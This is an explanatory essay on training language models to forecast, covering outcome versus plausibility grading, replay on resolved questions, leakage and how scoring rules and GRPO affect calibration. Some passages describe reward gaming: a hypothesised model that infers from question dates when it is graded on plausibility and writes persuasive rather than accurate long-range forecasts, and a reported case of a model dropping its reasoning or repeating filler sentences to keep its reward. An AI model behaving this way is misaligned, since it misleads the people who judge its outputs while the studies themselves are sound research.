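The model, a version of Qwen3.6 with 35 billion parameters, searched the web in stages. After each stage it condensed its findings into notes, discarded the raw search results, and received a separate grade. It first learned this routine from example transcripts, then trained on the grades with PPO. From before the graded training to after it, the model's Brier score improved from 0.192 to 0.151 on 229 ForecastBench questions and from 0.162 to 0.147 on 126 Polymarket questions, where it was still worse than the market's 0.134.

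This shows that a model can learn something useful about forecasting from outcome-blind grades, but the conditions were favorable. The starting model made many errors that a judge can see, and the training was light, with one pass through 680 questions in 136 updates. The horizons were also short. The Polymarket questions were due to resolve the next day, and the ForecastBench questions had resolved within about two and a half weeks. It remains unclear whether accuracy would keep improving over a much longer run, or on questions a year ahead.

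The result also depended on the set-up. When the model kept all its research in one long context and received a single grade at the end, training with PPO on the same checklist barely changed its ForecastBench score and worsened its Polymarket score from 0.221 to 0.238. GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which compares several answers to the same question, improved both scores in that set-up.

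Chai and colleagues argue that process grades are better than outcomes because outcomes are noisy, and a lucky guess can beat sound reasoning. They prove that grading each stage gives a less noisy training signal with the same average effect. The proof assumes that each grade equals the change in the forecast's expected final reward. If the grades consistently favor something else, they train the model in the wrong direction, even if they contain little noise.

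They also examined 150 attempts by advanced models at 30 questions, and found that the models predicted the right outcome about as often when their reasoning contained errors as when it didn't. They conclude that bad reasoning can't be detected from outcomes. The finding could also mean that the errors people notice have little effect on accuracy, and 30 questions are too few to tell which explanation is right.

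### Accurate at one month, impressive at three

In practice a developer would probably grade forecasts on outcomes when those arrive in time and on plausibility when they don't. This is how Requiem, the fictional model in Arun's April 2026 essay, came to be reliable at one month but only impressive at three. One hypothesis is that the model uses the date, which forecasting questions nearly always include, to infer which kind of answer will be rewarded. Training could then produce careful forecasting for near dates and persuasive writing for distant ones.

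Such a model would be hard to catch. Its record on short questions would be excellent, and everyone expects long forecasts to be worse. The clearest warning would be mistakes about intermediate events, like Requiem's. (Arun's proposed remedy is to grade each forecast against the model's own next one.)

No published experiment seems to have tested this hypothesis, but a developer could do so with questions that have already resolved. They could train one copy of a model on outcomes at every horizon, and a second copy on outcomes for horizons up to 30 days and a reward model's grades for longer ones. If the second copy's accuracy dropped sharply just past 30 days and the first copy's didn't, the switch from outcomes to grades would be the likely cause.

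The nearest data come from Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn to Forecast Stock Prices?*, who trained models on real share returns at horizons from 1 to 126 trading days. A forecast scored 0 if it got the direction wrong, and up to 100 if it got the size of the move right as well. The larger trained model averaged 56.4 at horizons of up to 10 days and 52.3 at horizons of 21 days or more. The smaller one averaged 49.3 and 43.7. The long tasks weren't simply harder, since GLM-5.3, which had no such training, scored 48.9 on the short ones and 57.4 on the long ones. So a model can be weaker at long horizons even when outcomes set the forecast reward at all of them, and a gap alone would not show that a model like Requiem was gaming its grader. (The test tasks were ones where the evidence available at the time pointed toward what later happened, so the scores overstate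 how predictable shares are.)

### Does short-horizon skill carry over?

The split between horizons may never appear, because good one-month and three-month forecasts rely on many of the same habits. Both require finding comparable past cases, reading the resolution rule carefully and weighing evidence sensibly. Training might strengthen these general habits instead of teaching separate ones for each horizon.

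Both good and bad habits spread between tasks. Liang and colleagues tested their shopping chatbots on recognizing made-up answers to factual questions, a task unrelated to shopping. The original Llama-3-8B scored 0.57. The version trained on immediate ratings fell to 0.50, and the version trained on ratings given after simulated results scored 0.58. If that is typical, grading short forecasts on their outcomes could improve long ones, but grading long forecasts on plausibility could also make short ones worse.

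Accuracy may not always carry over from short-range forecasts to long-range ones. *Temporal horizons in forecasting* (2025) studies neural networks that predict how a system changes over time, and proves that, under certain conditions, a network trained to predict far ahead will also predict well at shorter range. A network trained at short range may not predict well far ahead, because small errors can grow with each step. The result concerns numerical systems and may not transfer to a language model that makes forecasts from the news.

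Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, found that the ranking of models can reverse as the forecast horizon lengthens. They asked 28 language models to forecast a range of possible values for quantities such as population and treasury in simulated strategy games. Models with better general benchmark results made better forecasts at the shortest horizon (a rank correlation of 0.67) but worse ones at the longest (−0.42). Forecasts of historical measles outbreaks showed a similar reversal between 2 and 16 weeks. The stronger models detected rapid growth and extended it further, which made their forecasts more accurate until the growth stopped.

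The reversal is limited to a particular kind of question. It didn't appear in artificial data with steady growth, even when a crash followed, and the stronger models still did better on yes-or-no questions about the same games. Merrill and colleagues didn't train any model on one horizon and test it on another. Still, a developer who checked only the short forecasts would have picked the wrong models for the long ones.

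Skill learned on short questions is most likely to carry over to long ones when nothing in training works against it. Requiem's developers used a separate reward for long questions, which was for something other than accuracy. They could have left those questions out of training and relied on whatever skill the model had learned from the short ones. The long forecasts might still have been mediocre, but training would not have rewarded the model for disguising that.

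## Training on questions that have already resolved

In August 2026, a developer would have to wait until November to grade a forecast of the Senate races, but could immediately grade a forecast of last year's elections. Replay uses past events like these, provided the model has no information about their outcomes. A language model's training text ends at a date called its *knowledge cutoff*, and the model has no information about later events unless someone supplies it. If the cutoff was a year ago, the developer can grade the model's forecasts against a year of outcomes that weren't in its training text.

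### How replay works

1. The developer picks a model with a known cutoff.
2. The developer collects questions that resolved after the cutoff, or has another model write them from news reports.
3. For each question, the developer picks a forecast date and freezes the evidence, so that the model can read only what was public by that day.
4. The model writes several answers, each ending in a probability.
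5. A program scores each probability against the known outcome.
6. The training software makes the higher-scoring answers more likely, and the next batch begins.

In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) tested a model by having it forecast, as of 11 June 2026, whether Donald Trump would have a diplomatic meeting with Iran by 30 June. The question resolved as no. Suppose a model in training answers this question four times, with 10%, 20%, 30% and 60%. Afifi and colleagues use 1 minus the Brier score as the reward, so these answers earn 0.99, 0.96, 0.91 and 0.64. The first three are above the average of 0.875 and the fourth is below it, so training makes the first three more likely and the fourth less likely, however well argued the fourth is.

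If the chance of a meeting was really 30%, the 10% answer was overconfident and lucky, but such luck mostly averages out over thousands of questions.

Replay often uses a second language model too, but to determine outcomes rather than judge forecasts. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash to determine from later news whether each event had happened. Gemini labeled the events before training began and without access to any forecasts, so the forecasting model can't raise its reward by writing something that influences those labels. Gemini's mistakes still add noise to the rewards.

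With old questions, a developer can grade forecasts against outcomes within seconds and doesn't have to grade them on plausibility instead. Old questions also have an advantage over live questions graded the next day, because websites have had more time to report the answers. In the live system that Han and colleagues built, an average of 36% of questions had no retrievable answer at the scheduled time, often because websites were late to report it, and the system discarded those questions.

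### What replay has achieved

In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) started with 10,000 resolved questions from Polymarket. For each one, they picked a random date while the market was open and gave the model news headlines from before that date. They later added about 100,000 automatically generated questions. With seven forecasts combined per question, their 14-billion-parameter model reached a Brier score of 0.190, better than the 0.202 of OpenAI's much larger o1. Polymarket's own prices scored better than both, at 0.151.

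*Future-as-Label*, from January 2026, trained a larger model, Qwen3-32B, on far fewer questions. On 293 Metaculus questions written by people, the model's Brier score improved from 0.247 to 0.179, compared with 0.211 for a model from the same family with seven times as many parameters. However, the starting model barely beat a constant forecast of 50%, and a good forecaster would be harder to improve by this much.

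Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events* (2026), written with the forecasting company Mantic, describes training from a stronger starting point. Mantic's research software first gathered material on each of about 10,000 questions, and gpt-oss-120b then learned to forecast from that material. The model's score rose from 38.6 to 45.8 on a logarithmic scale where always answering 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. The gain is roughly equivalent to raising the typical probability it gave to the actual outcome from 65% to 69%. The trained model slightly outscored Gemini 3 Pro, then one of the strongest models. Without Mantic's research and forecasting tools, training added only 3 points.

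Unlike those three systems, *ALPHABET* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lets the model choose what evidence it sees, and makes searching part of the training. The model, GLM-4.5-Air, searches a news archive, reads articles, runs calculations and then reports its probabilities. It forecasts the same event on several dates, and each forecast is graded separately against the eventual outcome, so 1,028 events supplied 3,965 training tasks.

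| Model trained | Training questions | Before | After | Equal probability on every answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | About 110,000 | 0.215 | 0.190 | 0.25 |
| Qwen3-32B | 5,120 | 0.247 | 0.179 | 0.25 |
| gpt-oss-120b (higher is better) | About 10,000 | 38.6 | 45.8 | 0 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 1,028 events | 0.731 | 0.626 | 0.771 |

The rows use different test questions, and the last row also uses a different scoring formula. Many of its questions have more than two possible answers, and its score adds up the squared errors for all the answers, so 0.626 is a much better result than it would be on the ordinary Brier scale.

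Training on several dates per event helped most with early forecasts. Compared with a version trained on only one date per event, the full version scored 0.072 Brier points better on forecasts made more than 14 days before the market closed, and 0.017 better on forecasts made in the last three days. This is encouraging for longer-horizon forecasting, although the longer horizons here were only weeks.

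Ye and colleagues also separated the skill of finding evidence from the skill of using it, by giving various models the same sets of articles. The articles the trained model found improved each model's score by 0.011 to 0.016. Given the same articles, the trained model beat the untrained one by about 0.06, and with no articles it was still 0.035 better. So most of what it learned was how to turn evidence into probabilities, and some of that was probably general knowledge of how often such questions resolve each way. Such knowledge can improve scores by itself. In Mantic's test, a forecaster who answered 18.8% to every question (the share of similar questions that had resolved yes in the previous tournament) would have scored 22.3.

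Afifi and colleagues let their model search during training as well, on 2,113 Polymarket questions. It scored 0.254 (lower is better), ahead of four well-known models given the same tools, including Claude Opus 4.5 at 0.256. However, a constant forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25, and the market scored 0.189. The researchers deliberately chose hard questions, keeping only those with a market price between 10% and 90%. Training reduced the model's average calibration error from 0.185 to 0.128 and raised the share of questions it finished from 79% to nearly all.

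### Answers the model remembers

All these results depend on the model not knowing the outcomes. *Leakage* is when information from after the forecast date reaches the model, which can happen through its memory, its search results or the questions themselves. Leakage makes a test overstate how good a forecaster is. It does more harm in training, because it rewards the model for recalling or guessing the answer in ways that won't work on a real future question.

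The obvious way for a model to answer a resolved question without forecasting is to remember the answer. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) gives the example of a model reading a 2021 statement by the US central bank. If its training text included commentary from 2022, the model doesn't need to work out from the statement that inflation will rise.

A faint memory is enough to spoil a score. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, model leakage as a pull that moves the forecast some fraction *w* of the way toward the true outcome. The remaining error is then (1 − w) times the honest one, and because the Brier score squares the error:

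share of the Brier score removed = 1 − (1 − w)²

If a model that doesn't know the outcome gives a 60% chance to an event that happened, its Brier score is 0.16. If it partly remembers the outcome and forecasts 80% instead, its score falls to 0.04. That reduction is three quarters of what it would get from knowing the answer outright.

Zhang and Stadie show that the usual check for memorized answers, comparing a model's scores on questions from before and after its cutoff, doesn't work. They scored five leading models only on questions that had resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so none could have memorized an answer. Four of the five still did noticeably better on the older questions, because a model's training data is more informative about the world near its cutoff than about the world a year later.

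Two better checks need outside information. One looks for a sudden rise in error right at the cutoff, because memorized outcomes stop there, while general knowledge becomes outdated gradually. The other compares the model with a similar one that has an earlier cutoff. *DatedGPT* (Yan, Tang and colleagues, 2026) introduced a family of small models that allows this comparison. The models rated news headlines as good or bad for a company's shares. The link between the rating and the next day's return was about a sixth stronger for a version that had trained on text from after the headline than for versions that hadn't.

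Official cutoff dates are unreliable. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, found that a version of GPT-4o with an official cutoff of October 2023 described a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping on 15 November when they told it that its cutoff was November. They concede that it may have guessed, because newspapers had discussed the visit in October. A model's release date is a safer limit, since its weights can't contain anything later.

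*Future-as-Label* may not meet this stricter standard. It relies on all its training events falling after Qwen3's cutoff, but according to *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025), Qwen3 has no official cutoff, and its weights were released in April 2025. *Future-as-Label*'s training forecasts date from July 2024 to January 2025, and its test forecasts start in February 2025. The untrained model's poor scores suggest that it remembered few of the outcomes, so the problem is probably small. Ye and colleagues avoided it by starting their questions four days after their model's release.

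### Search results and questions that give the answer away

Search engines' date filters are unreliable. Paleka and colleagues searched for the Japanese group Nihon Hidankyo in pages from before October 2024, and got a page with a January date that mentioned the group's Nobel Peace Prize, which the committee announced in October. Even when pages are dated correctly, their ranking can reveal later events. A search for "wuhan" limited to pages from before December 2018 put the city's Institute of Virology near the top, a ranking that made sense only after the COVID-19 pandemic.

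Developers have tried several filters. Chandak and colleagues use a news archive that nobody can edit afterward, and include only articles published at least a month before each question resolves. Afifi and colleagues allow live searches but filter the results in three steps. The first blocks prediction-market sites, the second removes pages and lines with dates after the forecast date, and the third uses a language model, Claude Haiku, to screen each remaining result.

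Strict filters also reject good evidence. Claude Haiku made no errors on a set of labeled test cases, but in the run about Trump and Iran the filter rejected a Wikipedia article about the US leaving the nuclear deal in 2018 and a page about the 2024 election. The model was forecasting an event in June 2026, and in its first few steps it had little evidence except material on Trump's first term and the 2024 campaign. Training with so little recent news may teach a model to rely on general background.

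Leakage through the choice of questions is easier to overlook. Paleka and colleagues compare it to a visitor from 2035 asking whether people will find alien life before 2040. The answer must be yes, because otherwise the visitor couldn't know it yet. Similarly, a developer in 2025 who collects resolved questions might include "Will Sudan experience a civil war before 2036?" That question can resolve early only if the answer is yes. At least 3.8% of the questions in one well-known data set were of this kind, and at least 10% in another. A model that trains on them could learn to say yes whenever the deadline is far off, which would ruin its live forecasts.

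The remedy is to keep only questions whose deadline has passed, so that each one could have resolved either way. Turtel and colleagues applied this rule in 2025 when they built their test set.

Questions written from news reports have a different bias, because newspapers mostly report things that happened. The questions can also contain the answer. Chandak and colleagues had one model write questions from 248,000 articles and another select the best. More than 40% of the selected questions included the answer word for word, despite instructions not to include it. Training on the unfiltered questions made the forecaster worse. Training improved it once the researchers removed the leaked answers, and applying all their filters gave the same performance with a third as many questions. The full set of filters kept only 7% of the original questions.

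The last kind of leakage comes from training itself. A model trained on who won an election has a clue about who won the primaries. Paleka and colleagues point out that training on the questions in date order would prevent this, but would also make every question short-range, since the model would already have learned the previous weeks' outcomes. Mantic's result is vulnerable to this problem because its training questions ran to December 2025, while its test questions came from a Metaculus tournament in the second quarter of that year.

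It isn't clear how much the order of the questions matters. In 2025 Turtel and colleagues trained on their questions once, in order, because the model began to memorize outcomes when it saw the same questions again. Chandak and colleagues found no notable difference between date order and random order. Thinking Machines' *Forecasting with RL*, a ready-made recipe for training on resolved questions, goes through its 1,024 questions twice, but most of the improvement comes in the first pass.

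### Why the horizon is limited

A replayed question has to be asked after the model's cutoff and resolved before today, so its horizon can't be longer than the time between those dates. Mantic's questions ran from August 2024 to December 2025, which allows a horizon of at most 16 months.

Very few questions can get near that limit. A question with a one-month horizon could start at any time in the first 15 months, but one with a one-year horizon would have to start in the first four, between August and December 2024. All the one-year questions would then span December 2024 to August 2025, so a single surprise in those eight months, such as a change in US trade policy, could decide many of them. Thousands of such questions would therefore provide far fewer independent training examples than their number suggests.

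Testing makes the limit tighter. If a developer trains on one-year questions and then tests on one-year questions that begin after the last training outcome, the cutoff must be at least two years old. In practice, horizons have been much shorter. Afifi and colleagues set their forecast dates 7 to 90 days before resolution, and *Future-as-Label* used horizons from days to several weeks.

The limit is also worst for the newest models, which developers most want to train. In December 2026, a model with a July cutoff has five months of usable questions, and developers must wait again for questions to resolve with each new model. Paleka and colleagues note that cutoffs have been moving closer to release dates, so a developer who trains a model before releasing it has fewer and fewer resolved questions to use. Market prices could stand in for the missing outcomes, and Levy (2026), in *Reinforcement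 Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, measures forecasts by their closeness to market probabilities, but a market price is itself a forecast.

Training on questions that resolve quickly may help with ones that take years. Chandak and colleagues checked their model's forecasts of events up to 2028 for contradictions, such as giving an event a higher chance of happening by 2027 than by 2028. Training improved the model by 44% on a measure of how much money a trader could make from such contradictions. Consistent forecasts can still be wrong, though, and nobody can score these for accuracy yet.

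### Models with older cutoffs

A model that knew nothing after 2013 could train on ten-year forecasts today. The simplest way to get an earlier knowledge cutoff is to use an older model, but the available ones have cutoffs only a few years back and are weaker than current models. The alternative is to build a new model from old text.

Yan and colleagues did this for every year from 2013 to 2024. Each of their twelve models has 1.3 billion parameters and trained on about 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), which took about 2,000 hours of computing on A100 chips. They also had to write new examples to teach the models to follow instructions, because existing examples come from modern people and models and may contain later knowledge. They built each example almost entirely from the words of a document from the right period.

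The date-limited models contain no information from after their cutoff dates, but they are too weak to be useful forecasters. On MMLU, a four-option multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, the 2013, 2017 and 2024 versions all scored between 23% and 24%, no better than guessing. The four forecasting models in the table above have between 14 and 120 billion parameters. The computation needed for training grows roughly with the number of parameters times the amount of text, so a model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens would need about 7,700 times as much as the date-limited models did, or around 15 million hours on the same chips. The developer would have to repeat this training for each cutoff date.

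*Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026) describes larger models, with up to 4 billion parameters and a trillion training tokens. They come close to ordinary models of similar size in common-sense reasoning and language comprehension. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) uses a much earlier cutoff, before the First World War. It is hard to keep later text out of old sources. One earlier model, trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875, still writes "Digitized by Google".

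*Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes an easier way around the limit by training on events from before the cutoff that the model recalls poorly, or on invented counterfactual events. Using poorly recalled events would make decades of questions available. But under Zhang and Stadie's formula, a model that has half forgotten an outcome can still earn most of the reward for knowing it. Invented events have no true outcome, so whoever writes them has to decide what would have happened.

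### What replay leaves ungraded

Replay works best when the answer is a probability or a short phrase. For example, a language model can check whether a forecast of who would become Ukraine's prime minister in July 2025 names Yulia Svyrydenko. Chandak and colleagues trained on about 50,000 such questions, with a reward that depended on both the answer and the stated confidence. By their own checks, the language model's *answer matching* was right at least 95% of the time. They left out long-form forecasts because it is unclear how to grade them.

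*Prediction is hard, especially about the future*, a post on the blog Strange Loop Canon, describes a September 2025 experiment in which the blog's author, Krishnan, trained a tiny model on a laptop to predict the next day's news. The model wrote eight short paragraphs for each headline, which were to be graded against the next day's news. Krishnan first asked a small language model to judge how close each prediction had come, but it made too many mistakes. Krishnan then switched to a measure of *semantic similarity*, which compares the meanings of two texts numerically. As Krishnan acknowledges, this measure can rate two texts as close when they have opposite meanings. For example, "The central bank will raise rates" and "The central bank will cut rates" differ by only one word.

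In the best run, about three quarters of the reward came from similarity. The rest came from a format score, which rewarded paragraphs for looking like good forecasts by naming a direction, a time frame and the likely causes. Krishnan reports that the model got better at predicting headlines but says this may have been noise. A reader of the blog objected that much of a newspaper is predictable without understanding anything, since a local paper will always have crime and building disputes. A stronger judge would match predictions to events more accurately, but it would still have to score vague or partly correct paragraphs, and a model can learn to exploit how it scores them.

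Outcomes also don't grade the reasoning behind a probability. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) trained models with 8 billion parameters to predict which of two research ideas would do better on a benchmark. They drew 11,488 pairs of ideas from published results in language processing. A prediction counted as correct only if the model chose the right idea in both orders, so random guessing would score 25%. A model trained directly on the right answers to give only its choice scored 77.1%, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5. The test wasn't a strict forecast, because the training and test ideas came from the same years.

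The researchers also wanted explanations, so they used reinforcement learning to reward correct choices that came after some reasoning. Partway through training, the model stopped writing reasoning and still received the format reward. When they penalized short answers, it repeated the same three or four sentences before choosing. This is *reward hacking*, which means raising a reward in ways its designers didn't intend. The model's accuracy was 72.7%, so anyone watching only the results would have missed the problem.

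Showing the model some explanations from published papers before this training helped one training method produce coherent reasoning. With another method, the reasoning shrank to superficial claims, such as that an idea was better because it was more recent, even though the descriptions gave no dates. Both versions scored 71.35%, so the outcome reward could not favor the one with better explanations.

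For some uses this doesn't matter, because a good probability is useful without an explanation. But a city council deciding on a police budget will want reasons, and a developer who wants to reward good reasons has to go back to judging them by how they look. Turtel and colleagues did this on a small scale in 2025. They used an automatic scorer that deducted points for nonsense, to stop their model from writing gibberish, and could add a bonus for the quality of the explanation.

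Finally, replay can train a model only on the kinds of questions that have already resolved. Polymarket has many questions about sports and cryptocurrency, and 74% of Afifi and colleagues' training questions were about politics, crypto or finance. Skills learned on one kind of question don't always carry over to another. Chandak and colleagues found that training only on questions with short written answers didn't improve their model on yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, so they had to train on both kinds. But the best of Mule and colleagues' models improved from 13% to 49% with training on pairs of ideas from fields it hadn't been trained on, such as speech synthesis and chemistry. GPT-5 scored 46% on these pairs with no special training.

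A developer can find such gaps only where there are known outcomes to test against. There are none yet for the first decade of a technology that people have just started to use, or for the effects of a new law unlike any that a government has passed before.

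## What proper scoring rules guarantee and what they leave open

Replay needs a formula that turns a probability and an outcome into a reward, and a bad formula can train a model to exaggerate even when every outcome is recorded correctly. Suppose a developer penalizes the distance between forecast and outcome, so that a 70% forecast receives a penalty of 0.3 if the event happens and 0.7 if it doesn't. A model whose evidence supports 70% would then receive an average penalty of 0.42 for forecasting 70%, but only 0.30 for forecasting 100%. The Brier score squares the distance instead, which makes 70% the forecast with the lowest average penalty.

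### Why the Brier score favors the true belief

Under a proper scoring rule, no forecast has a better expected score than the forecaster's true belief. The rule is *strictly proper* if every other forecast has a worse expected score. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) gives the example of counting a forecast as right if it falls on the correct side of 50%, which is proper but not strictly proper. Someone who believes an event has a 70% chance of happening would expect the same score from forecasting 51%, 70% or 99%.

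To see that the Brier score is strictly proper, suppose the forecaster believes the event has probability q and states p. The score is (1 − p)² if the event happens and p² if it doesn't, so:

expected score = q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The forecaster can't change the first term, which comes from the uncertainty of the event. The second term is zero when p equals q and positive otherwise. Here are the expected penalties for someone who believes the probability is 70%, under this score and under the *log score*, which is based on the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened.

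| Stated probability | Brier score | Log score (as a cost) | Plain distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0.21 | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| 90% | 0.25 | 0.76 | 0.34 |
| 100% | 0.30 | Infinite | 0.30 |

The guarantee applies to the recorded outcome, which may be wrong. Paleka and colleagues cite an error rate of 1% to 5% for a system that used web searches to resolve generated questions. If 3% of recorded outcomes are wrong at random, the forecast with the best expected score for an event with a 99% chance is about 96%. The derivation also assumes that the probability q stays the same whatever the forecaster says, which fails if the forecast influences the event.

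Adding another reward to the score can also break the guarantee. Ye and colleagues prove that their reward for correct formatting doesn't change the best forecast, because a perfect forecaster can earn it in full. A grade for plausibility may change it. For example, if graders like confidence and their approval adds 0.1 × p to the reward, where p is the reported probability, the best report for an event with a true probability of 70% becomes 75%. A developer who wants to reward good explanations alongside accuracy therefore has to keep the explanation grade from depending on the reported probability.

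### Brier score or log score

Both scores are strictly proper, but they penalize errors very differently. If an event happens after a forecaster gave it a 1% chance, the log penalty is 4.6. At 0.1% it is 6.9, and at zero it is infinite. The Brier penalties for the same three forecasts are 0.98, 0.998 and 1. *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2024) notes that critics fault the log score for being unbounded and sensitive to small changes in the forecast.

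A few confident mistakes can produce log penalties large enough to dominate a training update. The Mantic team, whose forecaster Thinking Machines described, found training more stable with the Brier score. They suggest this is because the score stays between 0 and 1, which makes the updates less noisy.

A developer can cap the log score's penalty, but the score is then no longer proper. Ye and colleagues treat any probability below 0.1% as 0.1% when they calculate the penalty. If an event has a 0.05% chance, a forecaster does slightly better by saying zero, since the penalty is the same if the event happens and the score is better if it doesn't. The effect is tiny, but a minimum higher than 0.1% would affect more forecasts. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, avoided the problem by letting their models state only probabilities from 1% to 99%.

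The Brier score only lightly penalizes a model for badly underestimating the chance of a rare event. Suppose a disaster has a 1% chance and a model says 0.01%. The error adds only 0.0001 to the expected Brier score, compared with 0.036 for the log score. Paleka and colleagues give an example with 50 questions about coin-toss events and 50 about events with a 5% chance. A forecaster who predicts all the rare events perfectly but knows nothing about the coin tosses averages about 0.125. One who knows nothing about the rare events beyond their 5% chance, but improves from 0.25 to 0.15 on the coin tosses, gets a better average of about 0.10. Training on the Brier score would likewise mostly reward improvement on questions near 50%, which suits election forecasts better than disaster warnings.

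### Evidence not found and evidence misstated

A model that searches for its own evidence can make a poor forecast in two ways. It can miss relevant articles, or it can draw the wrong probability from the ones it found. Ye and colleagues prove that, under a strictly proper score, the expected shortfall from the best possible forecast is exactly the sum of two parts:

- The *information gap* is the loss from using only the evidence the model found instead of everything available on that date.
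- The *reporting gap* is the loss from stating a probability other than the one the found evidence supports.

For example, suppose the articles a model has read support a 65% chance of "yes" on a yes-or-no question. In half of such cases, the unread articles would raise this to 80%, and in the other half they would lower it to 50%. The information gap is the average squared difference between these fully informed probabilities and 65%, which is 0.15² = 0.0225. If the model's forecast is 75%, the reporting gap is 0.10² = 0.01. The model's expected Brier score is then 0.0325 higher than that of an ideal forecaster who had read everything.

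A proper scoring rule determines the best forecast for given evidence, here 65%, but not the best search. Reading the missing articles would improve the score by 0.0225 on average, so the rule does favor better searching, but a difference that small is hard to detect in training. A 75% forecast scores 0.0625 if the event happens and 0.5625 if it doesn't, so luck can easily hide the benefit of a good search in any one case. The reward also applies to everything the model wrote for that forecast, including searches, reasoning and final probability, without identifying which of them helped. Ye and colleagues point out that the total can improve without both gaps shrinking.

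Both did shrink in the researchers' own run. The researchers also trained the same starting model with Chandak and colleagues' method, which supplies the articles and rewards only the answer and stated confidence. When this model later had to do its own searching, it averaged 8.3 tool calls per forecast, down from 12.4 before training. Its Brier score on their main test was 0.765, worse than the untrained model's 0.731. Less searching may only partly explain the worse score, because the method produces one answer with a confidence level, and the researchers had to divide the remaining probability equally among the other options.

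Notes for later use are even harder to reward. Ye and colleagues tried a version that carried a notebook from one forecast date to the next. They scored each forecast separately, so a note earned no reward for improving later forecasts. The version with the notebook scored 0.630, no better than the 0.626 without it.

### How GRPO can undo properness

A proper score can still train a model to exaggerate if the training software processes the rewards badly. GRPO in its usual form harmlessly subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, but it then divides the result by the group's standard deviation, and this division can lead the model to exaggerate.

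Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening and the model writes two answers, 70% and 80%. If the event happens, the 80% answer has the better Brier score by 0.05 (0.04 against 0.09). If it doesn't, the 70% answer is better by 0.15 (0.49 against 0.64). On average, the 70% answer is better by 0.3 × 0.15 − 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.01, as a proper scoring rule guarantees. But if training subtracts the mean reward and divides by the standard deviation, the better answer gets +1 and the worse one −1 whatever the size of the difference, because the standard deviation of two rewards is half the difference between them. The 80% answer then gets +1 in seven cases out of ten, so training favors it.

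The same thing happens in larger groups. Without the division, each possible outcome k affects the average update in proportion to its true probability, q(k). The division multiplies that influence by 1/(spread of k + ε), where the spread of k is the standard deviation of the rewards the model's answers would get if k happened, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Rescaled to add up to 1, the new weights act as the probabilities that the proper score now rewards:

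new target for k = [q(k) / (spread of k + ε)] ÷ the sum of the same expression over all outcomes

Now suppose a large group of answers clusters near 75%. At that point, a small change in p changes (1 − p)² at a rate of 0.5 and p² at a rate of 1.5, so the rewards are three times as spread out if the event fails to happen. If ε is negligible, the new target is:

(0.7 / 0.5) ÷ (0.7 / 0.5 + 0.3 / 1.5) = 1.4 / 1.6 = 0.875

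The division shrinks the penalties for overconfidence more than the rewards for it. Once the answers reach 87.5%, the same calculation gives a target of about 94%, and the target keeps rising toward 100% as the answers follow it. For events with a true chance below 50%, the target falls toward zero. The log score has the same ratio of spreads, so switching to it doesn't help.

This rarely matters in mathematics, where a problem has one correct answer, so the division changes how much weight each problem gets in training but not which answer the reward favors.

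Bereket and Leskovec first showed the effect with artificial data. They created 10,000 yes-or-no questions in 20 categories, each with its own true rate of yes answers, and used the log score to train a minimal model to state a probability for each category. With ordinary GRPO, the model learned to give the lowest available probability to every category with a true rate below 50% and the highest to every category above it. They then used data from real experiments to train Qwen3-4B, a small language model, to predict whether turning down a given gene with the gene-editing technique CRISPR would strongly affect a particular pattern of gene activity.

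| Training method | Calibration error, artificial data | Accuracy | Calibration error, gene experiments | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 75% | 0.292 | 67% |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 75% | 0.036 | 68% |
| PPO | 0.005 | 75% | 0.038 | 67% |

Calibration error is the average gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies, and accuracy is the share of forecasts on the correct side of 50%. Anyone who measured only accuracy would have missed the problem. Bereket and Leskovec calculated the updates that training on the Brier score would produce and found a similar bias, though they didn't train a model this way.

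Ye and colleagues ran that test on a much larger model and real news events. With the log score as the reward, the model's final Brier score (lower is better) was 0.779 with the division and 0.687 without it. With the Brier score as the reward, the figures were 0.763 and 0.673, but roughly half of that difference came from invalid answers, which received the worst possible score. Out of 3,188 answers, 121 were invalid with the division and 3 without it. The division still made the valid forecasts significantly worse, mostly by making them too confident, while the difference in accuracy was not significant. Under the theory, the division could also make forecasts too cautious on questions with more than two possible answers, or move probability between options in other ways.

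The fix is to leave out the division and keep the subtraction. Subtracting the average multiplies the expected update by 1 − 1/G, where G is the number of answers in the group, without changing its direction. With four answers, the expected update is three quarters as large. Chandak and colleagues, Mantic, and Turtel and colleagues (in their 2025 system) all leave out the division.

### Prizes for the best score

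With two answers, dividing by the standard deviation meant that training rewarded only which answer scored higher, not by how much. Forecasting tournaments that award prizes by rank give people the same incentive. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of two forecasters, one who believes an event has an 80% chance and one who believes it has a 90% chance. If both report what they believe, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks has a 20% chance. If she reports 95% instead, she wins if the event happens, which she thinks has an 80% chance.

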